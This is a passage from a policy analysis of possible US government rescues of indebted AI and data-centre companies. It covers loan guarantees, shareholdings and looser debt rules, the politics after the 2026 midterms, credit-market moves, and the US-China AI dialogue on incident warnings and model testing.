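| Guarantees on data-centre debt | Friar suggested them in 2025, then backed away | Bring lenders back, because taxpayers would bear the losses |
| Loans and tax credits | OpenAI asked the White House for both | Loans could replace missing lenders, while tax credits only lower costs |
| Government shareholdings | OpenAI offered a stake in itself, and Trump suggested one in Nvidia | Provide cash only if the government buys new shares |
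| Defence contracts | In July 2025 the Pentagon signed deals worth up to $200 million each with four developers | Provide steady income, but very little beside the cost of data centres |
| Looser rules | Regulators and the Senate have acted | Make debt easier to sell and projects quicker to build, without obliging anyone to lend |

The US government took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The People United reports that Trump calls stakes in AI companies "a beautiful thing". If OpenAI gave the government shares, it would receive no money but would gain a powerful owner with a reason to prevent its failure.

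A federal stake in Nvidia would expose the government more widely, because Nvidia's accounts list up to $118 billion of guarantees and the government would share the losses if the companies Nvidia supports failed. Daniel Horowitz, a conservative commentator, reports in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that Nvidia's board has reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive under pressure from Trump, who then raised the idea of a federal shareholding. Horowitz opposes all this and thinks "beat China" has become an excuse for treating every financing problem as a national-security emergency.

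Critics on the left describe a quieter kind of rescue. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, borrow a distinction from the law professor Cheryl Block. An overt bailout gives a company cash or guarantees, and a covert one helps it through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. Their examples come from the past few months:

- The Securities and Exchange Commission signalled in the summer that it would exempt some data-centre debt from important requirements, which makes the debt easier to package and resell.
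- On 12 November, as investors were selling AI shares, the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents.
- The Senate then passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which favours the energy policies the industry wants and would help companies build data centres. The House had not voted on it when the article appeared on 25 November.

The word "bailout" doesn't quite fit all three, since a faster permit helps a healthy company as much as a failing one. But the changes to debt rules are directly relevant to a credit shock, because they could keep lenders interested for longer and spread the eventual losses more widely.

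### How federal support would change the contrast with China

In America, lenders currently decide which AI projects go ahead, and they bear the losses if they choose badly. Federal guarantees would shift some of those decisions and losses to the government, as in China.

If a company could borrow at the US government's rate of nearly 5%, it would pay about $2.3 billion a year for five years on $10 billion of chips, compared with $3.2 billion at the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds. More importantly, lenders with a guarantee would again cover most of the price of the chips. Horowitz reports that insurance against a CoreWeave default cost 1,314 basis points a year this autumn. At that price, a free guarantee on $10 billion of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds would be a large subsidy, worth about $1.3 billion a year.

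A federal rescue would also do more than a Chinese one over the next two years, because American companies can buy Nvidia's best chips and so get far more computing power for the same money. The Chatham House scenario, in which China gains while American companies cut back, therefore depends on the US government not intervening.

Federal money would create some of the problems that China has. In 2009 Chinese banks favoured state-owned companies, probably because they expected the government to rescue them. Lenders who expected Washington to save OpenAI or CoreWeave would lend to them at lower interest rates than to a better-run company without connections to the White House. Expecting a rescue also encourages companies to borrow more before the crisis.

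A government that pays can also set conditions. Washington forced out General Motors' chief executive when it rescued the company in 2009, and it could require embedded evaluators or a limit on self-improving AI in return for a guarantee. Such conditions would give it more power over frontier developers than the voluntary accord that Trump and six companies signed in September, and companies that had run out of other lenders would have to accept them. Washington would have no such power over Google, which doesn't need the money.

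### After the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and will take over in January. They plan many bills on AI systems and data centres. In October, two of their leading members on finance, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, drafted a House resolution against bailing out AI companies and their lenders in case of a crash, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. The resolution compares AI borrowing with the housing bubble and says Congress should instead help the people a crash would harm. They argue that investors who kept the profits should also keep the losses. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, an Open Markets Institute report, also urges policymakers to prepare to refuse bailouts.

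The average spread on American high-yield bonds rose to 348 basis points on the Thursday after the election, the highest since May 2025, CNA reports. Bonds for Galaxy's Helios data centre fell to about 89 cents on the dollar, which raised their yield to 13% from the 9.875% that Galaxy offered in July. Technology shares were also falling that week, so politics explains only part of the rise.

Legislation to slow AI could therefore cause some of the credit trouble that slows it further. Karen Choi of Capital Group expects the uncertainty to leave 2027 spending mostly unchanged, because companies have already committed the money, but to affect spending from 2028 onwards. Peter Yanulis of Loomis Sayles sees an advantage in stricter rules, which would mean fewer new bonds and let the market absorb the existing ones. A moderate slowdown might protect stronger borrowers from a worse shock later.

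The bills need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. After the vote he signalled that he was open to safeguards, but Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer also quote him as refusing to "allow" any "robust regulation" of AI. Most guarantees and loans would need money that Congress controls, so a Democratic majority can block an overt rescue more easily than it can pass a law to slow AI development. The administration could still help companies through contracts and looser rules. Some resistance to a rescue also comes from the right. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects that government shareholdings would concentrate power in Washington.

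### The dialogue with Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called talks with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

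By 11 November Bessent was saying that the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him on its aims. Each country would be able to warn the other quickly about serious AI incidents, and the two would compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Neither aim would limit how fast either country builds.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but does not define them. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*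 (2026) reports that Trump told the wider summit the same day that America opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The agreement is compatible with Trump's opposition to global rules if he will accept a bilateral deal but no international regulator.

A credit shock would probably do little harm to the incident channel, which costs almost nothing and serves both countries whoever is ahead. If it slowed releases, it could give officials more time to agree on testing methods. IFP wants Washington to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of checking compliance. A slump would be a good time for that work, because the methods would be ready before companies could afford to race again.

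A shock that mainly hurt America would make an agreement on pace harder. American officials would have less of a lead to bargain with, and Chinese officials could expect better terms by waiting. Chips would remain the main dispute. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures over the November rule on foreign data centres. Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. In a deep slump, Nvidia's need for customers might bring that date forward. Easier access to chips is one of the few things America could offer in return for a Chinese slowdown, but it would also give away part of the advantage that Amodei wants to rely on.

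Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, a week after the new Congress takes office.
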